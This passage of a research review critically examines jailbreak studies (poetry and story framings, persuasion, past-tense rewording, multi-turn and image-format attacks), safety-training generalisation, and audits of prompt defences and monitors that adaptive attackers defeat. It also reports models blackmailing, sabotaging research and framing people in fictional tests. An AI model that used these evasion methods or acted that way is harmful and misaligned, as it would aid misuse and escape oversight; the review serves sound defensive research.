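In January 2026 the lab published a second study, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), which placed harmful material in short science-fiction stories and presented the request as literary analysis. The researchers wrote 40 of these prompts by hand and sent them to 26 models, the 25 from the poetry study and one newer model. The average success rate was 71.3%, and individual models ranged from 33% to 94%.

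The share of unsafe answers varied by subject, from 95.0% for manipulation and 89.7% for cyberattacks to 51.5% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and 46.2% for loss of control. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that developers train models more intensively against weapons requests, and that manipulation blends more easily into a story.

Neither explanation is testable with these data, because the study has no plain-prose control. Its first hypothesis was that the stories would succeed more often than equivalent direct requests or ordinary fiction, but the team reports no results for either comparison. Models may answer many requests about manipulation regardless of phrasing. The stories also already contained some of the harmful material, so a judge could mark an answer as unsafe for repeating what the researchers had supplied, which is less serious than giving a user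 new information.

It is also unclear how many prompts the 71.3% covers. The captions for the results by subject, provider and model size refer to the ten best-performing prompts, while the caption for the results by model refers to all 40. If the 71.3% covers only the best ten, the average for all 40 could be as low as 17.8%.

The published rates fit the larger set better. With ten prompts and one answer to each, every model's rate would be a multiple of 10%, but the rates include 94%, 77% and 61%. The models' rates also average 71%, and most of the provider figures match the averages of their models, so the tables seem to describe the same answers. Some answers are probably missing, since 40 prompts could produce a rate of 92.5% or 95% but not 94%.

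The team calls the rise from 62% for poems to 71.3% for stories an escalation, but the comparison doesn't show that stories are the more effective framing, because the two studies used different requests and neither figure has a control.

### Results on models from 2026

The same lab has since tested newer models, this time with a control. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote AILuminate prompts in five framings modelled on work in the humanities, including the story framing. They tested 31 models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Direct prompts produced unsafe answers 3.84% of the time, and reframed prompts did so about 55% of the time. Averages by framing ranged from 36.8% to 64.7%.

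Flaws in the method probably account for some of the gap, but it is so large that they are unlikely to account for all of it. Each framing also gave the model a scholarly task, so the comparison does not isolate style. The judges had to mark an answer as unsafe whenever they were uncertain. They would rarely be uncertain about a flat refusal, which is the usual response to a direct prompt, but a long interpretation of an obscure text leaves much more room for doubt. The instruction would therefore raise the measured rate of unsafe answers more for reframed prompts than for direct ones.

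As with the poems, success rates for reframed prompts varied widely between models, from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for the weakest model. Averaged over all models, weapons requests succeeded slightly more often than other kinds, the reverse of the pattern in the story experiment. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave no unsafe answers about weapons. The published percentages imply about 45 weapons prompts per model, so a true success rate of up to roughly 6% would still be consistent with none succeeding. Even so, the results indicate that some developers have made refusals in this area hold across several unfamiliar framings.

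Independent replications of the poetry and story results on models from 2026 are hard to find. The lab withheld the story study's prompts and answers because they could be dangerous, though other researchers can apply for access. It did not publish the hand-written poems either. The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* that the data should be public.

### Persuasion with matched controls

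The most careful design comes from a University of Pennsylvania team. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. The principles are authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity (a sense of shared identity).

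For each principle, the team wrote one prompt that used it and a control of similar length, tone and context that did not. The request was always for help making one of six regulated substances. The team tested three models that reason before answering, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and ran each combination of prompt, substance and model 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. A language model rated the answers as no, partial or full compliance, and its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters.

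Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The increase appeared in all 21 combinations of model and principle and was statistically significant in 19. Because the controls were so similar to the persuasive prompts, this is strong evidence that social cues can change whether a model refuses. *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), an earlier version of the work, found a larger increase with GPT-4o mini, from about 33% to 72%. The team attributes the difference partly to that model not reasoning before it answered and partly to an easier request, which was to insult the user.

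The 16-point increase doesn't measure the effect of persuasion on requests in general, because the team deliberately chose substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused. For those requests, persuasion roughly doubled the odds of compliance, from 0.55 to 1.05. If it also doubled the odds for a request that models complied with 1% of the time, the rate would rise to about 2%. The experiment doesn't show whether persuasion has the same proportional effect on requests that models almost always refuse.

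Average compliance with the controls ranged from 19% to 57%, although they all concerned the same six substances. In the published example, the control for commitment is just the plain question, and controls of this kind obtained help in 47% of conversations. Four of the seven persuasive prompts did worse than that. The scene or context they shared with their controls apparently made the models more cautious, and the persuasion only partly reversed this. Lennart Meincke told Penn Today, in *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards*, that people can get past protections with basic persuasion techniques. The data support this for commitment and some of the other prompts. The rest increased compliance only relative to controls that were less successful than simply asking.

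Two other teams varied tone or social pressure and included a neutral control. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models more than ten million multiple-choice decisions about patient care, each including an instruction to do something unsafe. Some versions added pressure, such as an order from a superior or a warning about consequences. Without a safety reminder, the models chose a harmful option in 14.3% of the neutral cases and 16.0% of those with an order from a superior, the most effective kind of pressure. A one-sentence reminder to check or escalate unsafe instructions lowered these rates to 8.3% and 9.6%, a larger effect than any of the pressures had. The exact figures need some caution because the paper's overall averages lie outside the ranges for the separate conditions.

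Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, rewrote harmful requests in eleven emotional tones and tested them on 16 models, most of them small and all now old. They report that tone raised success rates by up to 57 percentage points. This figure appears to count a request as successful if any of the eleven tones worked, while the neutral wording had only one try. On one of their three benchmarks, the average success rate across the 16 models was 10.4% for the neutral wording and between 2.3% and 13.8% for the individual tones. Most tones were no better than the neutral wording for an attacker with a single attempt on that benchmark, but an attacker who could try all eleven would succeed 36.1% of the time on average.

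Framing effects therefore range from under two percentage points to more than fifty. The largest come from prompts that rewrite the whole request and add a new task, and the smallest from prompts that leave the request unchanged and add a social cue.

### Whether the supply of framings is inexhaustible

After experiments with poems and stories, Bisconti and colleagues concluded that similar vulnerabilities can keep emerging and that developers cannot remove them by adding filters for particular patterns, because the space of culturally coded discourse is "too vast to enumerate".

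This is certainly true of individual wordings, but much less clear for families of attacks. Two successful framings show that the problem was not peculiar to poetry, but not how many other framings would work, because the same two results could occur with ten workable framings or ten thousand. The benchmark with five framings adds examples but has the same limitation. One lab chose all of these framings and has not reported how many others it tried without success.

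Poems, folktales and theological debates are different genres, but they belong to one family of attacks if they work for the same reason. The experiments with explicit vocabulary suggest they might, since all of these genres let a writer avoid the words that models have learned to refuse. Bisconti and colleagues think mismatched generalisation and competing objectives probably both contribute to the success of the poems and the stories. If so, defenders can infer little from the number of genres about how many weaknesses they have to fix.

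Defenders also don't need to list every framing if they can remove framing in general. Panda and Rai had a second language model rewrite each prompt in neutral language before the target model received it. On the benchmark described above, this reduced the average success rate from 36.1% to 11.0%, close to the rate for the original neutral wording. A single procedure covered eleven tones. However, an emotional tone is easier to remove than an allegory, and the experiment did not include prompts designed to survive the rewriting.

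Sorokoletova and colleagues examined the attention patterns inside Qwen3-14B, which record how strongly the model draws on each part of the prompt as it writes. A simple classifier using these patterns could distinguish verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy, but it could predict whether the answer would be unsafe with only about 66% accuracy. A developer could probably build a reliable detector for poems, but it would not reliably identify the ones that lead to unsafe answers, and refusing all poems would mean refusing harmless requests too.

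Measuring how many distinct framings work would require a different experiment, in which researchers draw framings from a list fixed in advance, report failures as well as successes, and work out which successes had the same cause. Training a model against one framing and checking whether it also resists the others would test for a shared cause more directly, but none of these studies did this.

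## Experiments on whether safety training carries over to new wordings

Developers can train a model only against attacks they know about, so the value of the training depends largely on how well it works against attacks they don't know about. In 2023 Wei and colleagues found that Claude v1.3 resisted role-play attacks but not other kinds, although they could only infer what Anthropic had trained it on. In later experiments, researchers either trained the models themselves or took requests a model already refused and measured how far the refusals carried over to new wordings.

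### The held-out design

In a held-out test, researchers divide a collection of attacks in two. They train the model on one part and measure the attacks' success rate on the other, before and after training. If the rate falls, the training has carried over to attacks that were not in its training data.

The meaning of the result depends on how the researchers divide the collection into training and test sets. Suppose it contains ten harmful requests, each in ten framings. Holding out some of the requests tests whether a model that has learned to refuse one request inside a story will also refuse a different one inside a story. Holding out some of the framings is a harder test because it shows whether training on stories also protects against persuasion. Splitting the hundred prompts at random is the easiest test, since nearly every request and every framing will appear in both sets.

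As with any test of a defence, the researchers also have to measure over-refusal.

Outsiders can rarely run this design on a commercial model, because they don't know what its developer trained it on. They can instead choose requests that the model refuses when they are worded plainly, assume that its training covered them, and vary the wording. This shows which wordings the model no longer refuses, but not what further training would achieve.

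### Past-tense requests in 2024

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had a language model rephrase 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, and gave each of eight models up to 20 rewordings of every request. By one judge's count, the models complied with between 0% and 23% of the direct requests, and with at least one rewording of between 27% and 98% of the requests. A second judge put the second range at 9% to 66%. Allowing 20 tries inflates these figures, but GPT-4o complied with 57% of the requests after a single rewording, compared with 1% when they were made directly.

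Known attacks had meanwhile become less effective. GCG strings worked on 47% of requests to the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to GPT-4o, yet GPT-4o was more vulnerable to requests reworded in the past tense. Past-tense rewording succeeded most often, on 98% of requests, against R2D2, another of the eight models, which had extra training against GCG. That training gave no obvious protection against a change of tense, but the result doesn't show that it did harm, because R2D2 also complied most often with direct requests.

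OpenAI's o1 models, which had learned to reason about the company's usage policies before answering, complied with about 80% of the past-tense requests, though often in less detail. They sometimes answered requests that the summaries of their reasoning had described as potentially harmful. An input filter in front of these models blocked 78% of the direct requests and 27% of the past-tense ones, so the filter, like the models' training, was much less effective against past-tense requests.

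Andriushchenko and Flammarion then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, and tested it on the other 50. They mixed the refusals with ordinary conversations in different proportions and measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
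| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Fewer than 400 examples therefore cut the attack success rate from 74% to 0% on requests that the model had not seen in training. With 50 test requests, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, but the fall is unmistakable. Over-refusal rose sevenfold at the first setting that reached 0%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expected more data to improve this trade-off.

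Training on a known attack worked here, but the test was narrow. The held-out requests were new, but they used the same framing as the training requests, and the same model had written both sets from the same instructions. The experiment did not test whether learning to refuse questions about the past also helps with other framings. The models are all several generations old, so their individual rates are only of historical interest. It is more instructive that a developer can fix this kind of gap easily, but only after somebody has noticed it.

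### Questions close to a refused question

In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2025) tested how refusals hold up across many ordinary rewordings, beyond a change of tense. They started with 100 harmful seed questions and generated about 1,000 paraphrases of each, plus about 1,000 more varied questions per seed that were related in meaning. They did not instruct the generating model to get around safeguards, and they did not adjust the questions in response to the tested models' answers.

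GPT-4o refused all 100 seed questions, but for 67 of them it gave a harmful answer to at least one paraphrase. For 89, it gave a harmful answer to at least one of the more varied questions. Addepalli and colleagues conclude that current safety mechanisms may rely too much on a question's surface features and too little on its intent.

The figures of 67 and 89 are very sensitive to errors by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, then 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%, of the seeds would appear to have a successful rewording even if the model never gave a harmful answer. A threshold of ten successes per seed is much less sensitive to such errors, and GPT-4o still reached it for 38 seeds with paraphrases and 68 with the varied questions. In a separate test of GPT-4, Addepalli and colleagues asked each question four times and required at least three harmful answers. A paraphrase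 met this standard for 41% of the seeds, and a varied question for 82%.

The same data look much better for safety training when counted by question instead of by seed. On average, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to about 22 of every 1,000 paraphrases and 36 of every 1,000 varied questions. Training had therefore carried over to more than 96% of the new wordings, but a user who could ask a few dozen questions would still often get a harmful answer.

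Of the six models in this part of the study, three older ones sometimes answered the seed questions directly. The three newer ones, including GPT-4o, almost never did, even when asked 100 times, which led Addepalli and colleagues to suspect that the models' developers had trained them on these questions. The average rate of harmful answers to paraphrases was 27% in the older models and 2% in the newer ones, a thirteenfold drop. For the varied questions, the rate dropped about threefold, from about 10% to 3%. If they are right, the protection largely carried over to paraphrases, but less so to questions further from the originals. But the two groups differ in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

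The older models, which refused less, gave fewer harmful answers to the varied questions than to the paraphrases, probably because some of the varied questions had drifted towards harmless topics. To check for drift, Addepalli and colleagues converted each question into a vector and measured its similarity to the seed question by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, where 1 means the same direction. The success rate fell as they required greater similarity, but was still close to 80% at a similarity of 0.7. They ran this check on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had answered 29 of the 100 seed questions outright, so the result is weak evidence about models that reliably refuse the seeds.

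### One meaning in several structures

Drift is less of a problem when the researcher changes only how an input is delivered. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, compared the same harmful instructions in one message and over several turns, as text and as images, and in different languages. They propose that a model that responds safely to one input should also respond safely to another with the same meaning.

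None of the tested models met this standard. Average success rates were similar for attacks in a single message (21.0%) and over several turns (24.1%), but the attacks that worked differed greatly between the two formats. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only in a single message. A developer who had tested and fixed only one format would have missed many failures in the other.

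The differences were larger for images. Plain text succeeded at most 10% of the time on any of the six models in that test, while the most effective image format against each model succeeded between 25% and 72% of the time. The scoring did not separate refusals from failures to understand, so a low rate did not always indicate safety. The models properly understood fewer than 3% of the image instructions in Welsh and Tamil. Broomfield and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if any of its runs showed even slight engagement with the harmful request, which raises all the rates.

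Their proposed defence, the Structure Rewriting Guardrail, converts an unfamiliar input into the form that safety training has covered best:

1. A language model rewrites the input as an instruction in plain English.
2. The protected model answers the rewritten instruction.
3. If the answer is a refusal, the user receives the refusal. Otherwise, the model answers the original input.

The guardrail can work without a list of structures if its rewriter can interpret them. Broomfield and colleagues recommend a rewriter at least as capable as the model it protects, which is close to the safety-capability parity that Wei and colleagues called for. When GPT-4o was both the rewriter and the protected model, the attack success rate fell from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless inputs rose from 13% to 17%. That rise could be due to chance, because the test used only 90 harmless instructions, each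 in two structures. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used system from Nvidia, held the attack success rate to a similar 7% but refused 42% of the harmless inputs.

This is good evidence that a defence can cover structures without training on each one. But the test used only the two image attacks that had worked best against GPT-4o, and Broomfield and colleagues had created them before the guardrail existed. An attacker who knew about the guardrail could target the rewriter, because the original input reaches the model whenever the rewritten version looks harmless.

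Broomfield and colleagues exclude attacks that change the meaning of the input, but these semantic attacks are harder to rewrite safely. Turning an image into text doesn't require judging which parts of the message matter, whereas rewriting a request placed inside a story requires judging whether the story is a disguise. Removing the story may make the model refuse a novelist, while keeping it leaves any disguise in place.

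Models can also learn to refuse a prompt because of its structure, as the results of Maple and colleagues suggested. A Claude Sonnet model refused harmless instructions in unusual image formats 69% of the time.

### Whether new attacks are recombinations of old ones

The evidence so far suggests that safety training works on prompts similar to its examples and becomes less reliable on prompts that differ more. If attackers kept inventing new techniques, defenders would always be behind. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) hypothesizes that new jailbreaks largely recombine techniques from earlier ones, so training a model on those techniques can also protect it against combinations that nobody has tried yet.

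To test this, the team analysed 32 papers on attacks, published over two years. An automated process extracted the techniques, which the team calls adversarial skills, and compressed them into a shorter list of primitives by a method called sparse dictionary learning. In general terms, this method represents each item as a vector x and looks for a set of primitives d₁, …, dₘ such that

x ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₘdₘ,

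with most of the weights w equal to zero. Each item then consists approximately of a few primitives. Language models wrote readable descriptions of the results.

The team found that combinations of a few earlier skills explained unseen attacks well, and that the explanations improved steadily as the dictionary covered more skills. It then trained models on varied combinations of these skills instead of on complete attacks. The trained models were substantially more resistant to attacks left out of training, including multi-turn attacks, and over-refusal stayed low. Covering more skills was important for this result, and adding more data was not a substitute.

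If the hypothesis holds, the defender's task is much smaller. In a hypothetical dictionary of 50 primitives, there are 20,875 ways to choose up to three, and each choice can be worded in countless ways. If training on some combinations carries over to the others, the defender has to find the 50 primitives rather than all 20,875 combinations.

The recombination hypothesis is also compatible with most of the failures described above. R2D2 was trained against one token-level attack, which is a single ingredient, so the hypothesis gives no reason to expect it to resist a change of tense. These failures are evidence against narrow training. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* recommends training on as many ingredients as possible, and its held-out results test that advice more directly than any result from a model trained against one or two attacks.

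The dictionary analysis on its own is weaker evidence than the training results, because it is easier to describe an attack as a combination of old skills after seeing it than to predict it. A general skill, such as moving a request to a different setting, seems to include the past tense, but a defender who had listed that skill in early 2024 might well not have thought of changing the tense. The held-out training test avoids this problem because it measures whether the model resists the attack rather than whether someone can describe the attack plausibly afterwards.

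Both parts of the study depend on published attacks, which probably have more in common than attacks in general because researchers build on one another's papers. Someone working privately, or starting from another discipline, might use a skill that appears in none of the 32 papers. The steady improvement with coverage is encouraging, but it also means that missing skills matter, and nobody can tell from the study how many skills remain unpublished. The inventors of the held-out attacks also didn't know about this defence, and an attacker who did would have a reason to look for a skill outside the dictionary.

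The results suggest that the defences of broadly trained models fail only against attacks that contain a new ingredient, rather than against any new framing, at least where attackers draw on the published literature.

### Directions inside a model that bypass refusal

*HARC* found that some attacks suppress a model's internal refusal signal while leaving its recognition of harm intact, which may help explain why new wordings work. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, offer a mathematical account of how an attack can suppress one without the other.

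They treat a prompt as a point X in a continuous space, which is reasonable because a model converts each token into a vector of numbers before processing it. Suppose that a signal inside the model measures how strongly it leans towards answering instead of refusing. Let g(X) be the gradient of this signal, the direction in which a small change to the input raises it fastest. Let U(X) be the set of directions that affect the model's interpretation of the request as harmful. The refusal-escape direction is the part of the gradient that remains after removing everything in U(X):

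R(X) = g(X) − projection of g(X) onto U(X).

If R(X) is zero, any small change that makes the model more likely to answer also changes its interpretation of how harmful the request is. If R(X) is not zero, a small step along it makes an answer more likely without changing that interpretation. An attacker could in principle add up many such steps until the model answers.

Chen and colleagues prove that R(X) is an exact sum of contributions from different parts of the network. One contribution, the terminal source, is the mismatch at the end of the computation between what the model represents as harmful and what determines whether it refuses. This mismatch exists whenever refusal depends partly on something other than harm.

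They also prove that removing the escape directions can conflict with usefulness. The proof assumes that the relevant quantities are analytic functions, whose values on any small region determine their values on the whole connected region around it. The parts of the network that would have to cancel R(X) on harmful prompts also produce good answers to harmless ones. If these parts cancel R(X) exactly throughout a harmful region, their behaviour on harmless prompts in the larger connected region is fixed too. Unless good answers happen to require that behaviour, no setting of the model's parameters can both cancel R(X) throughout the harmful region and produce good answers to the harmless prompts.

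The conflict arises only for exact cancellation. The function 1/(1 + e^(−1000x)) is analytic and never zero, but it is below 10^(−43) for every x under −0.1 and almost 1 for every x above 0.1. A model could have escape directions that are practically zero on harmful prompts and still answer harmless ones well. The theorem does not establish how small developers can make them. A direction in the continuous space also may not lead to any text an attacker could type.

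Chen and colleagues tested five open-weight models against five kinds of attack, using 100 pairs of prompts for each combination. Each pair consisted of a request that the model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered. They moved in a straight line from the first to the second and found that the escape direction accounted for nearly all of the shift towards answering. In many cases the model produced a harmful answer within the first 5% of that line.

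The first of these findings is less informative than it sounds. Chen and colleagues used the gradient of the answering signal at the original request as a stand-in for U(X), rather than measuring the model's perception of harm independently. This makes U(X) a single direction in a space with thousands of dimensions for every token. Removing one direction from so large a space usually leaves nearly everything, so a share close to 100% is expected in most cases. Words that the attacker added also lie outside U(X) by construction. The experiments are consistent with the theory, but they are not strong evidence that the models still recognised the harm. The measurements in *HARC* are more direct evidence on that question.

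Chen and colleagues recommend that developers collect finished jailbreaks and also try to suppress the escape directions around harmful requests, which would address the causes of jailbreaks. They did not train a model this way, so it is unknown whether it would protect against held-out attacks.

### Training on principles and on examples

Developers face the same problem when they train a model to behave well on its own account. In these tests, the model has an opportunity to do wrong but nobody is trying to extract forbidden help, so the research concerns the model's own conduct more than jailbreaks. It is still relevant because the developers controlled the training and could compare different kinds of data directly.

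In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in fictional tests. They attribute the failures to a gap in the earlier safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas in the tests the model acted through software tools. They think the model mistook the scenario for the start of a dramatic story and relied on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave in stories. In one of the tests, the model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

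The researchers first tried to reduce misbehaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests and showed the assistant behaving well. This lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. Using examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

Training the model on cases like those in the test improved its behaviour on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on. Kutasov and colleagues point out that this kind of training is risky because it stops the test from revealing the problem while leaving most of the problem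 in place.

Examples less similar to the test worked better. In these, the user rather than the assistant faced an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gave advice. About 3 million tokens of these examples improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% after training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Even adding descriptions of unused tools to the ordinary safety training helped substantially, which fits the explanation that the earlier training had covered too few formats.

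Kutasov and colleagues make an exception for narrow problems. If a model is susceptible to one specific jailbreak, they consider it sensible to train on it directly. The past-tense experiment supports this advice, since a few hundred examples were enough. Training on reasons might also protect against jailbreaks unlike any in the training data, because a model that understands why it should withhold something has less need to recognise the wording, but these experiments did not test that.

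Anthropic reported more encouraging results in August 2026. It had Claude agents search for training methods that would correct ten kinds of alignment failure, one at a time, and measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. A model that improved from 60 to 90 out of 100, for example, would have closed 75% of the gap. The agents' methods closed between 26% and 96% of it, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

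These held-out results show that a fix can extend beyond the test that prompted it. But the agents knew which kind of failure they were trying to correct, so the withheld benchmarks were closer to new wordings from a known family than to a new family. Anthropic notes that some failures may be too rare or too recent to have a benchmark, and that it did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

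In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's interpretability team has made the science of generalisation one of its research priorities, partly so that developers can predict what a given kind of training will do before they rely on it.

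## Tests of defences against semantic attacks

Safety training may not cover a new wording, so developers can add defences around the model. Many published defences blocked almost all attacks in their inventors' own tests. Those tests mostly used token-level attacks or a fixed set of old prompts, so they provide little evidence of how well the defences work against semantic attacks or attackers who know the defence.

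### Six defences and their assumptions

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit of six defences that act on the prompt. For each defence, they identified the property of attacks that it depends on. They then predicted the results they would see if semantic attacks lacked that property, and fixed these predictions before inspecting the data.

The SmoothLLM defence changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority verdict. The audit used ten copies and changed one character in ten, which is enough to disrupt a GCG string but not a prompt written as a story.

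Erase-and-check deletes tokens one at a time from the end of the prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. The method suits attacks that add a filter-confusing string after a plain harmful request, because one of the deletions will leave only the request, but a semantic attack may not contain a plain request for the deletions to expose.

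Self-denoised smoothing hides a random share of the tokens (30% in the audit) and asks the model to fill in the gaps. It does this seven times and takes a majority vote. An odd string rarely survives, because the model replaces its missing parts with ordinary text. But a semantic attack is already ordinary text, and the model can usually infer the hidden parts from the rest. Semantic smoothing instead uses seven rewrites of the prompt, such as paraphrases or summaries. These also remove odd strings, but they leave a semantic attack intact if they preserve its meaning.

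The fifth defence is a filter that blocks prompts with high perplexity. Its inventors had already warned that it misses prompts written by people.

The sixth defence, a sequential monitor, watches for attacks that take several turns. After each turn i, a scorer produces a number ℓᵢ, which is positive if the turn looks more like part of an attack than part of a harmless conversation. The monitor keeps a running total,

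Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ),

and stops the conversation when the total reaches a threshold. For a given rate of false alarms, this rule has the best possible worst-case delay in detecting a change, at least in the long run. The proof requires the scores to be positive on average once an attack has begun. If every message looks harmless on its own, the total keeps falling back to zero.

### Results of the audit

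Pratap and colleagues ran six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters on a local machine. They collected 100 single-turn prompts from more than 40 public sources, such as forums, code repositories and research datasets, and added some of their own. The 13,800 records include many repeated runs of the same prompts under different settings, and 6,000 come from a separate multi-turn test.

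With no defence, attacks succeeded 13.33% of the time on average. But four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, so every success came from Microsoft's Phi-4 and IBM's Granite 4.1.

| Defence | Average of six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.33% | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.17% | 38% | 49% |
| Erase-and-check | 13.16% | 20% | 43% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 10.66% | 36% | 28% |
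| Semantic smoothing | 16.00% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.53% | 11% | 52% |

The averages are of little use for judging the defences, because four of the models had no successful attacks to prevent. On Phi-4 and Granite alone, the average attack success rate was 40% without a defence and between about 32% and 47% with one. The biggest improvement was on Granite with self-denoised smoothing, but the same defence had a worse result on Phi-4. The perplexity score never crossed the filter's threshold in 3,000 records. A second rule in the same filter, based on token ratios, seems to have removed about a quarter of the records, which may explain the lower attack success rate on Phi-4.

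In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, attacks succeeded more often than without the defence. Pratap and colleagues conclude that defences can make a model less safe. However, five of the 11 cases involve erase-and-check or the perplexity filter, which only block prompts and so cannot make a model more willing to answer. One of the five is a rise from 0% to 11% for DeepSeek-R1. Some other difference between the runs must explain these five increases, perhaps random sampling or errors by the judge, and it could explain others too. The largest increase, for Phi-4 with SmoothLLM, would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the defence had no effect, so 30 comparisons would produce about one result that extreme. The audit is good evidence that these defences gave little protection, but only weak evidence that they did harm.

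The attackers in the audit sent prompts that were mostly already in circulation and did not revise them in response to the defence. The four perfect scores therefore show resistance to known attacks, and the models' developers may have trained against some of these prompts. Zero successful attacks in 100 prompts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

The multi-turn test suggests that this resistance was narrow. Attackers spread a harmful goal over four turns while the sequential monitor was running, and they succeeded in 42.10% of conversations. DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single-turn prompt, gave harmful help in 75.7% of its conversations. OLMo 3.1, from the Allen Institute, had the lowest rate, at 5.0%. The 42.10% rate is not comparable with the single-turn rates because the attacks were different. The test also had no run without the monitor, so it cannot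 show how many attacks the monitor prevented.

The monitor raised an alarm in 306 of the 2,526 successful attacks, or 12%, although its inventors had reported a success rate of 93% on their own benchmark. It also raised an alarm in 15% of the other conversations. Pratap and colleagues count these as false alarms, but the conversations appear to have been failed attacks, in which case an alarm was reasonable. Pratap and colleagues chose the rule for the running total because the original description of the monitor did not specify one.

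For single-turn attacks, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence. The audit did not measure over-refusal in the single-turn tests, and it left out output filters and systems such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen both prompts and answers.

### Why a valid guarantee may not apply

Erase-and-check comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let P be a plain harmful request and s any string of at most d tokens that an attacker adds to the end. If the defence tries every deletion of up to d tokens, then

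share of prompts P + s that erase-and-check blocks ≥ share of requests P that the filter flags.

One of the shortened versions is P itself, so erase-and-check blocks P + s whenever the filter flags P. This proof covers every possible string of that length, including strings nobody has written yet. In tests by the inventors of erase-and-check, the two versions of the filter flagged 92% and 99% of plain harmful requests, so the defence would catch at least that share of such requests, whatever string of that length the attacker added.

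A harmful request in the form of a story does not have the structure P + s, because deleting the end of the story leaves a shorter story rather than a plain request. The theorem still holds if P is the whole story and s is empty, but it then guarantees only that erase-and-check detects at least as many stories as the filter does alone. If the filter recognises 10% of the stories, the guarantee is 10%. The 92% and 99% figures were measured on plain requests and do not apply to stories.

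The audit's results fit this explanation. As Pratap and colleagues had predicted, letting erase-and-check delete more of the prompt made no difference. The attack success rate was 13.16% with deletion limits of 10%, 30% and 50%. Their account of 91 missed jailbreaks is harder to interpret. They attribute these to records in which every shortened version was unsafe, but a single flagged version should have been enough to block the prompt. "Unsafe" may mean something other than the filter's verdict here.

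SmoothLLM's guarantee similarly requires that changing some limited number of characters destroys the attack. Such conditions help people choose a defence, because they can be checked against the expected attacks before deployment. Pratap and colleagues recommend that the inventors of every defence state its main assumption in a form that others can test, even when the evidence for the defence is purely experimental.

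### What happens when attackers adapt

The audit's attackers used old prompts, whereas *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers who adapt their attacks to a particular defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. The reported success rates of earlier attacks on most of these defences were near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

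The automated attacks all worked in roughly the same way. A program proposed prompts, scored them by the system's response and revised the most promising ones. The team also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences. For each defence, the team chose the attack method it expected to work best, and it checked successful attacks by hand because automated judges can also be fooled.

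Most of the 12 defences were meant to stop prompt injection. Two of them, which emphasise the user's real task in the prompt, allowed as few as 1% of attacks on a standard test but over 95% of adaptive attacks. For a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of the four detectors that screen text for attacks, three missed more than 90% of adaptive attacks and the fourth missed 71%. Two other defences were designed mainly against jailbreaks. Adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against the one that adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model on examples of attacks.

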